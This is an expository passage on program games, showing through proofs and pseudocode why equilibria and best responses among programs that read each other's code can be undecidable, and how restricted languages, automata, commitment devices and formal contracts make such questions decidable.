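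Spreen (2014), in the lecture slides *The Continuity Problem, Once Again*, outlines a proof that uses Kleene's recursion theorem. A similar argument works directly in the game. Number all texts 0, 1, 2 and so on, and suppose that G cooperates with an always-halting opponent q. Call a program a table program if it stores its actions for finitely many texts and defects on all others. Then write this opponent:

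```
def Turncoat(input):
    n = the number of the text input
    if G does not output C on my_text within n steps:
        return run(q, input)
    t = the number of steps G takes to output C on my_text
    r = the first table program found that acts like q
        on texts 0 to t-1 and on which G outputs D
    return run(r, input)
```

Suppose G never outputs C on Turncoat's text. Then Turncoat does what q does on every input, so it is equivalent to q. But G cooperates with q and treats equivalent opponents alike, so it would have to cooperate with Turncoat. G must therefore output C on Turncoat's text after some number of steps t.

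Suppose a table program of the kind described in the code exists. Turncoat will find it, since G halts on every table program. Turncoat then acts like q on texts 0 to t−1 and like r from text t onwards. Since r also acts like q on the earlier texts, Turncoat is equivalent to r, and G would have to defect on it. But G has already output C. So no such table program exists, which means G cooperates with every table program that acts like q on the first t texts.

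The result extends from table programs to all always-halting opponents. Suppose that s is such an opponent, that it acts like q on the first t texts, and that G defects on it. The same argument with C and D exchanged gives a number u such that G defects on every table program that acts like s on the first u texts. Some table program acts like s on both the first t texts and the first u texts, so G would have to both cooperate with it and defect on it, which is impossible.

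The proof works because G must decide after finitely many steps. By then, Turncoat's code has fixed its actions on only t texts, and Turncoat can still do anything on the rest. Reading the code does not help G, because what the code does later depends on G's decision.

### Where the text does carry extra information

The theorem depends on G halting against every always-halting opponent. If a program that runs forever instead counts as defecting, which is one of the rules Oesterheld allows, then a program only needs to confirm that it should cooperate, and may run forever otherwise. Friedberg showed in 1958 that, for always-halting programs, an algorithm that can read a program's text can confirm some behavioural properties that it could not confirm just by running the program.

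An example in the spirit of Friedberg's shows how. Number programs by their texts, and suppose the opponent is program e. Our program runs the opponent on texts 0 to e and cooperates if the opponent cooperates on all of them. Otherwise, let n be the first text on which the opponent defects. Our program then runs programs 0 to n on texts 0 to 2n, and cooperates if one of them takes the same actions as the opponent on all these texts. If none does, our program runs forever.

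This strategy treats equivalent opponents alike, even though it appears to depend on the opponent's number. It cooperates with programs that always cooperate. It also cooperates with a program that first defects on some text n, if one of programs 0 to n reproduces the pattern of actions that accompanies that defection. An opponent that passes the initial test and defects only later meets this condition, because its own number is smaller than n and it reproduces its own actions.

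Yet the strategy's cooperation with CooperateBot does not follow from any finite list of CooperateBot's responses. Opponents that cooperate on all texts before text n and defect on text n can act in 2ⁿ different ways on the next n texts, but programs 0 to n can reproduce at most n + 1 of these. When n is 2 or more, some of these opponents therefore act in ways that none of those programs reproduces. The strategy never cooperates with them, even though they match CooperateBot on the first n texts.

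The strategy gets its extra power from the number e, which limits how complicated the opponent's behaviour can be. Someone with a sealed machine has no such limit, since after any number of responses the machine might still do something that only a very long program could do. Hoyrup and Rojas prove, in a very general setting, that a program's text gives the same usable information as its behaviour together with some upper limit on the length of the shortest program that produces that behaviour.

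If the language allows only always-halting programs and an algorithm can list them all, the same strategy can also decide when to defect. The programs with numbers up to n all halt, so the comparison ends, and the strategy can defect if it finds no match. Hoyrup shows that such examples exist for several standard classes, including the functions computable in polynomial time. However, he does not restrict the deciding program, which may have to be written in a more powerful language than the programs it examines. Collins and Young found a similar exception in the study of real numbers, for programs that can be proved correct from a fixed system of axioms. The Mathematics and Computation blog post *Sometimes all functions are continuous* (2006) remarks that even many experts overlook how much a closely related principle depends on the programming language.

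### What Rice's theorem leaves possible

Rice added that there would be "special methods for particular functions". For instance, a verifier can recognise CooperateBot by checking that the program contains nothing but `return C`, and more elaborate rules cover more programs.

A verifier can also return "don't know". Suppose that `verify(p, q)` always halts, that it returns "cooperates" or "does not cooperate" only when this is true, and that it returns "don't know" in all other cases. A player can use it as follows:

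```
def CautiousBot(opponent):
    if verify(opponent, my_text) == "cooperates":
        return C
    return D
```

CautiousBot always halts and is unexploitable. Every "don't know" may cost it a chance to cooperate, but it never gets −1.

Any such verifier must return "don't know" about at least one program. Suppose a version of Contrarian defects if `verify` returns "cooperates" about it, and cooperates otherwise. Either definite answer would be false, so the verifier has to return "don't know", and the program then cooperates. A person who trusts the verifier can work this out and add a rule that covers the case. Someone can then write a new Contrarian for the improved verifier, so verifiers can improve indefinitely without ever becoming complete.

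Rice's theorem also applies only to questions about behaviour. *On the Semantics of Intensionality* (Kavvos, 2016) calls questions about how a program is written "intensional". Its example of a program that deals only with such questions is a computer virus, which often reacts to patterns in the code it encounters, whatever that code does. "Does the opponent cooperate with me within a million steps?" is also intensional, since a slower program with identical behaviour can fail the test. It is decidable, because one can run the opponent for a million steps and stop. Other questions become decidable when the rules restrict the language in which players write their programs.

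CautiousBot's main difficulty is playing against a copy of itself, because each copy has to verify a program that also calls `verify`. If the verifier recognises only simple programs, it returns "don't know" and both players get 0. The copies can cooperate only if the verifier reaches a correct conclusion about a program whose action depends on the verifier's own answer.

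## Best responses and equilibria that cannot be computed

Each player in a program game chooses a program before any match begins. In an equilibrium, every player's program is a best response, so no other program would earn that player more against the programs the others submitted. A player might try to write one program that reads any opponent's program and responds as well as possible.

Rubinstein distinguishes two levels of best response. At the level of actions, a program responds best if no other action would have earned more against the action the opponent actually output. At the level of programs, it responds best if no other program would have earned more, given that the opponent reads whichever program it faces and may react to it.

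In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is dominant, so DefectBot is a best response to every opponent at the level of actions. At the level of programs, it earns 0 against CliqueBot, while a second CliqueBot would earn 2. No program is a best response to every opponent at this level, for a reason unrelated to computability. CliqueBot and its variant with the input renamed `rival` each cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so a program that earned 2 against both would have to match two different texts.

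At the level of actions, the limits of computation start to matter in games that have no dominant action.

### Two perfect predictors

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

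Suppose player 1 in matching pennies had an always-halting program, Match, that responded best to every always-halting opponent. Match would always show the same side as its opponent. Suppose player 2 also had such a program, Mismatch, which would always show the other side. If the two programs played each other, their actions would have to be both the same and different, so at least one of the programs cannot exist.

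In fact neither can. If player 1 had Match, player 2 could submit this:

```
def AntiMatch(opponent):
    if run(text_of_Match, my_text) == heads:
        return tails
    return heads
```

This is the same construction as OppositeBot, applied to coins. Match halts on every text, so AntiMatch also halts, and it shows the opposite side from Match. Player 1 can defeat Mismatch in the same way, with a program that runs Mismatch and copies the result.

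Match still fails to best-respond to AntiMatch if programs can randomise. Suppose programs may output a probability of heads, and let AntiMatch show tails if Match's probability of heads is at least ½, and heads otherwise. If AntiMatch shows tails, Match's only best response is to show heads with probability 0, but its probability is at least ½. If AntiMatch shows heads, Match's only best response is to show heads with probability 1, but its probability is below ½.

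### When running forever counts as an action

The argument changes if programs may run forever. Player 1 can then run the opponent and reply to whatever it does:

```
def Responder(opponent):
    action = run(opponent, my_text)
    return best_reply(action)
```

If the opponent never halts, Responder never halts either, so the result depends on how the rules treat programs that never halt. Rubinstein counts each such program as having played its player's default action. He then shows that if the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each player has a program, such as Responder, that is a best response to every opponent. If the opponent outputs an action, Responder plays the best reply to it. If the opponent runs forever, both programs count as playing their default actions, which are best replies to each other because they form an equilibrium.

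In the Battle of the Sexes, the players earn something only if both choose a or both choose b. An opponent designed to do the opposite of Responder has to run Responder, which runs the opponent, and so on without end. If both default actions are b, both players therefore play b, which is a best reply to b.

Suppose that player 1's default is a and player 2's is b. For any program F that player 1 submits, player 2 can submit a program G that runs F on G's text and makes the opposite choice. If F outputs a or b, the players' choices differ. If F runs forever, so does G, and the players' default actions also differ. So no program for player 1 responds best to every opponent, even though the payoffs are unchanged.

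Rubinstein also gives an example in which player 1's default action is not a best reply to anything. A program that runs forever plays this action, so a universal best responder would always have to halt, and a contrarian opponent can then defeat it. The game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, so the existence of such an equilibrium does not guarantee that a universal best responder exists.

By the same reasoning, the default actions assigned to faulty programs determine which player in matching pennies can have a universal best responder. If both default actions are heads, Responder works for player 1, because the coins match whenever both programs run forever. Player 2 then cannot have a universal best responder, because the two programs could not both best respond to each other. If the default actions differ, player 2 can have one and player 1 cannot.

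Rubinstein doubts that such results matter much for the study of bounded rationality, the subject of his book. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, machine size, and what players can calculate and observe. The dependence on default actions partly supports him, because an economist studying a firm or a voter would rarely know what "running forever" corresponds to.

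### Which opponents a rational player has to handle

The economists who first asked these questions wanted to know whether game theory's idea of a rational player made sense. Binmore (1987) began *Modeling Rational Players* with the disorder in equilibrium theory, where he could easily name ten rival notions, each with a serious claim to be the right one. In the second part, Binmore (1988) explored what modeling rational players as computing machines involves. Rubinstein credits many of the ideas in his chapter to Binmore and Luca Anderlini.

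Treating players as machines also avoids a problem with defining them as arbitrary rules that assign an action to every possible opponent. If there are at least two actions, there are always more such rules than players, so no set of players can contain one for every rule. Rubinstein therefore identifies a player with an algorithm that receives the finite description of the opponent's algorithm. Because programs also have finite descriptions, a program game can give every program the text of every other.

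Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, states that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. This also holds when all the machines are optimisers, so the result does not depend on contrarian programs that nobody would have a reason to submit. A contrarian program can also serve its player's interests, as in matching pennies, where AntiMatch wins every time it meets Match. Anderlini traces the results to the impossibility of always deciding whether a player is rational, which Rice's theorem would lead one to expect if rationality is a property of a program's behaviour.

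Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, reaches a more favourable conclusion by limiting the games to a natural class of solvable ones and the opponents to those who use rational algorithms themselves. His players' algorithms are also common knowledge. Within these limits, players can act rationally, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. He also shows that rationality is possible on many other domains, where a domain is a collection of games and opposing algorithms. But each domain requires its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

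The Battle of the Sexes shows why the domain matters. If every opponent in the domain always chooses a, the program that always chooses a is rational. If every opponent always chooses b, that program earns nothing, and the rational choice is the program that always chooses b. A player who knows which domain the opponent comes from can pick the right program without analysing the opponent.

Anderlini and Canning therefore agree about the mathematics of the general case but define "rational" differently. Anderlini considers a machine to have failed if it ever plays the wrong strategy, even if only against an unusual opponent. Canning calls an algorithm rational relative to the games and opponents it is meant for. Canning's definition suits program games better, because an equilibrium requires only that each program respond best to the programs actually submitted. But it assumes that somebody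 knows which domain the opponent belongs to, which is part of what the players need to find out.

### Repeated games

In a repeated game, players choose an action each round after seeing everyone's earlier actions. A strategy is computable if some program can work out the next action from this history. The programs here receive only past actions, not each other's code, so no program has to predict an opponent that is reading it. Even so, a player who knows the opponent's program exactly may be unable to compute a best response to it.

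Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave examples of two computable strategies for a game that is repeated forever, with the long-run average as the payoff. The first has no best response, and the second has a best response, but no program can carry it out.

*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) gives a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that has no best response. Player 2 defects until player 1 first defects, in round t. After that, player 2 defects only in rounds whose number is a multiple of t + 1, and cooperates in all others. If player 1 keeps defecting from round t on, player 1's average payoff is 3t/(t + 1), which is 1.5 for t = 1, 2.7 for t = 9 and 2.97 for t = 99. Player 1 gets −1 in each round of waiting, but these finitely many rounds don't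 affect the long-run average, so waiting one more round is always better. If player 1 waits forever, however, the average is −1.

For Knoblauch's other result, it is enough that player 2 asks questions that no algorithm can answer correctly every time. The following version adapts a construction by Dargaj and Simonsen. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Round 2ⁿ is question n, and player 1 answers it by playing C or D:

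```
def Examiner(history):
    T = number of rounds in history
    for each question n already answered:
        if program n halts on input n within T steps:
            right = C if its output was 0, otherwise D
            if player 1's answer to n was not right:
                return D
    return C
```

Examiner always outputs an action, because it runs each program for only T steps. If program n never halts on its own number, Examiner accepts either answer. If the program does halt, Examiner eventually detects a wrong answer and then defects forever.

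A player who knew all the right answers could give them in the question rounds and defect in all the others. Examiner would keep cooperating, since it checks only the answers. Questions become rare (ten in the first 1,024 rounds), so the average payoff would approach 3, the highest possible, which makes this strategy a best response.

No program can carry it out. Suppose some program answered every question acceptably against Examiner. Then someone could write a program that takes a number n, simulates the match up to round 2ⁿ, and outputs 1 if the answer to question n was C and 0 if it was D. This new program has its own number, k, and it halts on k. If the answer to question k was C, program k outputs 1 on its own number, so the right answer was D. If the answer was D, program k outputs 0, so the right answer was C. Either way, the answer to question k is wrong, so every computable strategy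 eventually faces permanent defection and averages at most 0.

The example seems a little unfair because Examiner lets one early mistake ruin player 1's entire future. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, use a gentler test that allows for a "grace period". They compare a strategy only with others that would have taken the same actions in some initial stretch of rounds, so an irreversible early mistake does not count against it. The result still holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where player 2 has a strategy to which an optimal reply exists, but no computable reply comes close to optimal even after a grace period. Player 2's strategy runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds.

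Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved a counterpart for discounted payoffs, where later rounds count for less. Earlier work had often modelled players as finite automata, which are programs with a fixed amount of memory. Every strategy that an automaton can carry out has a best response that an automaton can also carry out, but finding that response may require a more powerful machine. Nachbar and Zame showed that modelling players as Turing machines does not solve this problem, because in a large class of games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some Turing machine strategies have no best response that a Turing machine can carry out.

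Examiner is a poor choice for player 2, who gets −1 in most rounds against the ideal reply. Dargaj and Simonsen remove this weakness too. Their strategies follow an ordinary equilibrium path, such as mutual cooperation, outside the question rounds, and punish any departure from it. Player 2's computable strategy and player 1's uncomputable reply then form a Nash equilibrium in which both players can average 2. Two programs cannot play this equilibrium, because no program can carry out player 1's strategy.

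Dargaj and Simonsen also show that a game has computable strategies with no computable best response exactly when the opponent has some action that keeps the player below the player's highest possible payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection holds the player to 0, below the maximum of 3, so Examiner can use defection as a punishment. Matching pennies has no such action, because a player who knows the opponent's next action can always win the round. The player can therefore compute a best response to a known computable strategy by running the opponent's program on the history and playing the best reply to its output. Checking the condition takes one pass through the payoff table.

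Matching pennies is hard when programs read each other's code but easy when they read only past actions, because running the opponent no longer leads back to the program running it. Fortnow and Whang prove that a single computable strategy for repeated matching pennies is optimal against every polynomial-time opponent, without being told which one it faces. The strategy itself cannot run in polynomial time, because a polynomial-time opponent could then simulate it and do the opposite.

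### Checking a pair of programs

In a one-shot program game, players can submit only programs, so any best response is a program. If programs output single actions, a best response always exists, because there are only finitely many payoffs and some program earns the highest one available. But a player still has to find a best response, or at least recognise one.

A short derivation from the halting problem shows that no algorithm can do this in general. Let M be any program that takes no input, and consider:

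```
def LateCooperator(opponent):
    spare = len(opponent) - len(text_of_DefectBot)
    if M halts within spare steps:
        return C
    return D
```

LateCooperator always halts. It runs M for one step for each character by which the opponent's text is longer than the text of a particular DefectBot, and does not run M if the opponent's text is no longer than that. If player 1 submits LateCooperator and player 2 submits that DefectBot, LateCooperator does not run M, so both programs defect and both players get 0.

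Player 1 cannot gain by switching, because DefectBot defects on everything. Whether player 2 can gain depends on M. If M never halts, LateCooperator defects on every opponent, so player 2 can get no more than 0 and the pair is an equilibrium. If M halts after k steps, player 2 can add a comment to DefectBot that makes it k characters longer. LateCooperator then cooperates with the padded DefectBot, and player 2 earns 3 instead of 0, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

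The pair is therefore an equilibrium exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that could tell whether any given pair of programs is an equilibrium would decide the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Both programs in the pair always halt, so the question remains undecidable even if programs that run forever are excluded. The proof only requires a language in which a program can measure the length of a text and run M for a given number of steps.

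Accepting approximate equilibria, where the referee ignores gains smaller than some tolerance, does not help either. Player 2's possible gain is either 0 or 3, so for every tolerance below 3 the referee still has to find out whether M halts.

The same program shows that no algorithm can produce a best response to every always-halting opponent. Given LateCooperator, such an algorithm would output some program r. If M halts, a best response earns 3, so LateCooperator must cooperate with r. If M never halts, LateCooperator defects against r. Running LateCooperator on r's text would therefore reveal whether M halts.

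It is easier to show that programs are not in equilibrium than to show that they are. If the language allows only programs that always halt, and an algorithm can list them all, searching the list will eventually find a profitable switch if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends. No other algorithm can confirm every equilibrium either, because it would also confirm every case in which M never halts, which no algorithm can do.

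For programs that always halt, a limit on program length makes the question decidable, because there are only finitely many programs to search. Brute-force search is still infeasible. With 100 available characters and a limit of 1,000 characters per program, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts to try.

### Equilibria that nobody has to compute

A game theorist could reply that none of this undermines the concept of equilibrium, because the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not require anyone to know that the submitted programs satisfy it. If M never halts, LateCooperator and DefectBot are in equilibrium whether or not anyone can prove it. Players might also reach an equilibrium through habit, imitation or luck.

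The reply is correct about the definition, but it doesn't help a player who wants advice. Suppose M searches for a whole-number solution to an equation that nobody knows how to solve, and player 1 submits LateCooperator. DefectBot is a best response if the equation has no solution, but player 2 may have no way to find out whether it has one. Because of undecidability, any particular checking method will fail to settle some cases of this kind, however long it runs.

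Players can also avoid the hard cases by using programs like CliqueBot. CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, whatever that program would do, so the proof that two CliqueBots are in equilibrium covers every possible deviation. In the derivation above, player 1's program instead responds to the length of the opponent's text, which can take infinitely many values, and each value could change the result.

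CliqueBot also does not have to be a universal best responder. It responds best to CooperateBot, DefectBot and itself, but not to the variant with `rival`. That failure does not matter when the other player has submitted CliqueBot.

An algorithm can recognise a class of such equilibria by checking that all the submitted texts are identical, that they follow the template "if the texts match, play the agreed strategy; otherwise punish", and that the agreed payoffs are at least as high as the punishment payoffs. These checks require only text comparison and arithmetic. The algorithm would output "don't know" for all other programs, as CautiousBot's verifier does.

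Players who restrict themselves to this class can still reach every payoff profile that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows, because its proof uses programs of this form. But they must submit identical texts, so renaming a variable in one program still makes the comparison fail.

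## Restricting the programming language

Comparing program texts always gives an answer, but it cannot show that a program with an unfamiliar text would have cooperated. Players who want their programs to respond to behaviour can agree on a language too weak to express the undecidable cases. A weaker language makes more questions about its programs decidable, but players can write fewer strategies in it.

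### A language that can only compare

Tennenholtz's language lets a program store an action in a variable, branch with IF, THEN and ELSE, and output an action with DO. A condition can only test whether two items are equal, where each item is a submitted text, a player number, an action or a variable. A program cannot quote a text, examine its parts, or run it.

In a two-player game, a program in this language therefore has at most two responses for a given player, one for when the two programs' texts are identical and one for when they differ. Following the program's branches once for each case gives both responses. CliqueBot plays C when the texts are identical and D when they differ, while DefectBot plays D in both cases.

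This makes behavioural equivalence easy to decide. Suppose p and q have different texts. Given p's text, p plays its "identical" response and q plays its "different" response. Given q's text, p plays its "different" response and q plays its "identical" response. Given any third text, both play their "different" response. They are therefore equivalent only if all four responses are the same action, which means that both programs ignore their opponent. Follower, the program that behaves like CliqueBot and gets −1 against it, cannot be written in this language because it would have to quote CliqueBot's text.

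Checking for an equilibrium, which is undecidable in general, also becomes easy. A player who switches programs can either copy the opponent's text or submit a different text that plays the best reply to what the opponent's program does when the texts differ. The programs are in equilibrium if neither switch would earn either player more.

The drawback is that a program in this language treats all unrecognized programs alike. It cannot both cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot. It also cannot express "cooperate if the other program will".

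### Conditions on what the other player does

Van der Hoek and colleagues allow that last strategy by letting programs set conditions on actions instead of program texts. In their model, a strategy is a decision tree. Each node after the root is labeled with an action, and each path from the root to a leaf is one way of playing the game. Where the tree splits, one branch has a condition and the other has its negation, as in an if-else statement. For the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the tree has a single split, between C and D.

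The conditions are sentences of temporal logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" with words such as "next", "eventually" and "always", and their past-tense counterparts. The simplest sentences have the form "player 2 plays C". A strategy for a repeated game can be "defect if the opponent has ever defected", and it can also refer to the opponent's current or future actions. Model checking automatically checks such sentences against a description of a system. Here it always finishes, because the trees are finite.

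When each player's condition refers to the other's current action, neither program can go first. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore do not run the programs at all. They take a complete candidate outcome, consisting of one path for each player, and check whether it makes the condition on every chosen branch true. If it does, they call the outcome coherent. Finding one is like solving simultaneous equations, which can have no solution, one solution or several. In the table, "if" means "exactly when":

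| Player 1 cooperates... | Player 2 cooperates... | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| always | never | (C, D) |
| if player 2 cooperates | if player 1 cooperates | (C, C), (D, D) |
| if player 2 cooperates | if player 1 defects | none |
| if both cooperate | unless both defect | (C, C), (D, C), (D, D) |
| if player 1 cooperates | if player 2 cooperates | all four |

In the second row, both players use a matching strategy, which never cooperates with a defector. If one player rewords it as "unless player 1 fails to cooperate", the texts differ but the coherent outcomes stay the same, so the problem with `rival` disappears. However, mutual defection is now coherent too, whereas two CliqueBots always cooperate.

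Van der Hoek and colleagues also try a more demanding wording, "cooperate exactly when my cooperating implies that you cooperate", and report the same two outcomes. But if "implies" has its ordinary logical meaning, only mutual cooperation is coherent. An implication with a false first half counts as true, so a player who defects satisfies the condition for cooperating, which contradicts the rule. The new wording therefore rules out mutual defection, but it leaves no coherent outcome against DefectBot.

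The method extends to larger groups. Suppose two members of a three-person committee vote yes exactly when a majority does, and the third votes yes exactly when everyone does. These rules are consistent with all three voting yes, all three voting no, or the first two voting yes and the third voting no.

### The cost of finding a coherent outcome

Checking whether a given outcome is coherent takes polynomial time. Deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

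Van der Hoek and colleagues prove this by turning any Boolean formula into a set of strategies. Each variable in the formula becomes a player who can coherently choose either value. One further player either acts or abstains, and its strategy is to abstain exactly when the formula is false and it acts. If the formula is true, this player acts. If the formula is false, it would have to abstain exactly when it acts, which is a contradiction. A coherent outcome therefore exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. Each such choice gives one coherent outcome, so counting the outcomes is as hard as counting the formula's solutions, which is #P-complete.

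If two matching strategies play ten rounds, each round can independently be mutual cooperation or mutual defection, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coherent outcomes.

An encounter has exactly one coherent outcome if no decision depends on itself, directly or through other decisions. One can then settle the decisions in order, starting with those that depend on no others. Strategies that look only at past rounds, such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then repeat the opponent's previous action), meet this condition.

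In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the same condition rules out a cooperative equilibrium. Without circular dependence, at least one player's action does not depend on the other's. If that player cooperates, the other can switch to DefectBot and earn 3 instead of 2.

Van der Hoek and colleagues do not prove any results about equilibria, and coherence does not depend on payoffs. Turning their model into a program game requires a rule that selects an outcome when several outcomes are coherent or none is. This rule serves the same purpose as the default action for two programs that run each other forever. Two matching strategies are an equilibrium if the rule selects mutual cooperation whenever that is coherent, and mutual defection when nothing is. They are not an equilibrium if the rule selects mutual defection whenever that is coherent, because either player would gain by switching to CooperateBot.

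### Finite automata

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. In a repeated game, each state prescribes an action, and the opponent's latest action determines the next state. Here are two automata, A and B, which start in states A1 and B1:

| State | Action | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | C | A1 | A2 |
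| **A2** | D | A1 | A2 |
| **B1** | C | B2 | B3 |
| **B2** | C | B1 | B3 |
| **B3** | D | B1 | B3 |

We can check whether they are equivalent by running them side by side and listing every pair of states they can reach together. They start in (A1, B1), where both cooperate. If the opponent cooperates, they move to (A1, B2), and if it defects, they move to (A2, B3). From (A1, B2) they move to (A1, B1) or (A2, B3), and from (A2, B3) they move to (A1, B1) or stay there. No other pairs can occur, and both automata take the same action in each of the three, so they are equivalent implementations of tit-for-tat.

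If we change one entry so that B stays in B3 when the opponent cooperates, then cooperation leads from (A2, B3) to (A1, B3), where A cooperates and B defects. The search thus finds that A and B act differently after the opponent defects and then cooperates.

Two automata with m and n states have at most m × n pairs of states to examine. If each has 1,000 states, that is at most a million checks.

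Checking is this easy because the programs have limited memory, which also rules out some strategies. Van der Hoek and colleagues give the example of a strategy that answers every defection with two of its own. An opponent could open with any number of defections, so the strategy would have to keep track of an unlimited number of remaining punishments, which a program with a fixed number of states cannot do.

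In a one-shot game, an automaton could read the opponent's text one character at a time and output an action at the end. The same search would decide equivalence, but no such automaton could be CliqueBot. An automaton that accepts one text of n characters and rejects all others needs at least n + 1 states, one for each place in the text. If two places shared a state, it would also accept the text with the part between them cut out. A description that lists every state is therefore longer than n characters, so the accepted text cannot be the automaton's own description.

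### Loop-free programs with Boolean inputs

A loop-free Boolean program reads a fixed number of true-or-false inputs, combines them with "and", "or", "not" and if-else, and outputs an action. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ cases, so one can decide whether two such programs are equivalent by running both on every case. Brossard notes that checking every possibility also answers questions about how other programs behave, if both their running time and their number of possible states are limited.

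For 100 inputs, however, there are about 10³⁰ cases, and no known method is fast on every pair of programs. The problem is coNP-complete. If two programs are not equivalent, one set of input values on which they differ is a short proof of this, but there may be no short proof that two programs are equivalent. The problem is also as hard as any other in coNP. Given a Boolean formula F, we can write a program that cooperates if F is true and defects otherwise. This program is equivalent to DefectBot exactly when no input values make F true. A fast test for equivalence would therefore give a fast test for whether a formula can be made true, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

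Finding out what the program does on one particular input, which is all that a match requires, takes a single pass through its code.

Like the automata, Boolean programs have difficulty reading programs of their own kind. A Boolean program must mention each input it examines, so its text is longer than the list of those inputs. It therefore cannot examine every bit of a text as long as its own. Tennenholtz's language avoids this by including text comparison as a built-in operation.

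### Conditional commitment devices

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) replaces program texts with commitment devices. Each player chooses a device from a fixed set, and a table lists the action each device takes against each of the other player's devices. Every pair of devices has a definite outcome because a device responds to the opponent's device, not to the action that device takes.

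Their example of what can go wrong otherwise is two retailers who both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No two prices satisfy both advertisements. But suppose each advertisement consists of a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both retailers post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

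Another example is a divorce in which each side can hire a lawyer or go without. Tough lawyers always defect. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and defect against everyone else. With the standard payoffs, player 1 earns:

| Player 1's choice | vs flexible lawyer | vs tough lawyer | vs no lawyer, cooperates | vs no lawyer, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
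| **Tough lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **No lawyer, cooperates** | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **No lawyer, defects** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer does at least as well as the alternatives in every column, so both sides hiring one is an equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues call the arrangement voluntary because each side can still play the original game without committing. A side that does so also keeps its action private, since the other side's device cannot respond to it.

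Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two-player games that, unlike Tennenholtz's, includes payoffs that require shared randomisation. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, both players can sign a contract under which each also submits a sealed number, 1 or 2. Both play a if the numbers match and b if they don't. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability makes the two outcomes equally likely whatever the other player picks, so each player's expected payoff is 1.5. If the players sign different contracts, each plays a strategy that limits the other's payoff.

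One set of devices works for all the payoffs in the theorem, but it is generally infinite. A finite set is enough if the players accept probabilities that are multiples of 1/n for some fixed n.

### Contracts written as formulas

The lawyers can recognise each other because somebody put "flexible" in the table. In the 2009 working version of *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes object to restricting the available contracts like this to support a particular outcome, for example by adding a "reciprocal contract" to the list and declaring that two such contracts lead to cooperation. In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters observe that Kalai and colleagues restrict the contracts to avoid an infinite regress, in which each contract depends on how the other depends on it.

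*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) starts from a general formal language that can express arithmetic. Every text in the language has its own number, called its Gödel code. A contract is a formula that determines a player's action from the codes of the other players' contracts, and players may submit any contract that the language can define.

The working version shows how two such contracts can refer to each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Start with a formula that has a gap x:

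cₓ(n) = C if n is the code of the text obtained by inserting x into the gap of formula number x, and D otherwise.

This formula has a code, k. Inserting k into the gap produces the contract cₖ, which cooperates exactly when n is the code of formula number k with k inserted. Formula number k with k inserted is cₖ itself, so the contract cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all others, as CliqueBot does. The construction works the same way as a quine.

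This approach also gives a folk theorem when the players know each other's payoffs. If players have private information, however, a central designer who sets the rules for everyone can achieve outcomes that these contracts cannot.

Every contract specifies an action, but that action may be impossible to compute. For example, arithmetic can express "program number n halts", so a contract may cooperate with exactly those codes n for which this is true. No algorithm can compute this contract's action for every n, so defining contracts formally removes ambiguity without making their behaviour checkable.

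### Why the full checker must stand outside the class

If a restricted class of programs permits negation, no program in the class can evaluate all the others, even though they all halt.

Permitting negation means that for every program in the class, the class also contains one that plays the opposite action on every input. Suppose the class also contained Judge, a program that takes the text of any member q and outputs what q does when given its own text. The class would then contain this program too:

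```
def AntiJudge(opponent):
    if Judge(opponent) == C:
        return D
    return C
```

When AntiJudge runs on its own text, Judge has to output what AntiJudge does, but AntiJudge does the opposite of what Judge outputs. This is a contradiction, so Judge is not in the class.

One can picture the argument as a table with a row for each program and a column for each text:

| | CooperateBot's text | DefectBot's text | CliqueBot's text |
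|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C | C | C |
| **DefectBot** | D | D | D |
| **CliqueBot** | D | D | C |

The entries on the diagonal are C, D, C. AntiJudge's row begins D, C, D, so it differs from each program's row in at least one column, however many programs the table contains.

Like Judge, a program that can evaluate every member on every input cannot belong to the class, provided the language lets a program use one text twice. Such a program could do what Judge does by using the same text as both program and input. If programs in the class can refer to their own text, the class also cannot contain a program F that cooperates with exactly those members that cooperate with it. If it did, another member could run F's rule on its own text and do the opposite, as OppositeBot does.

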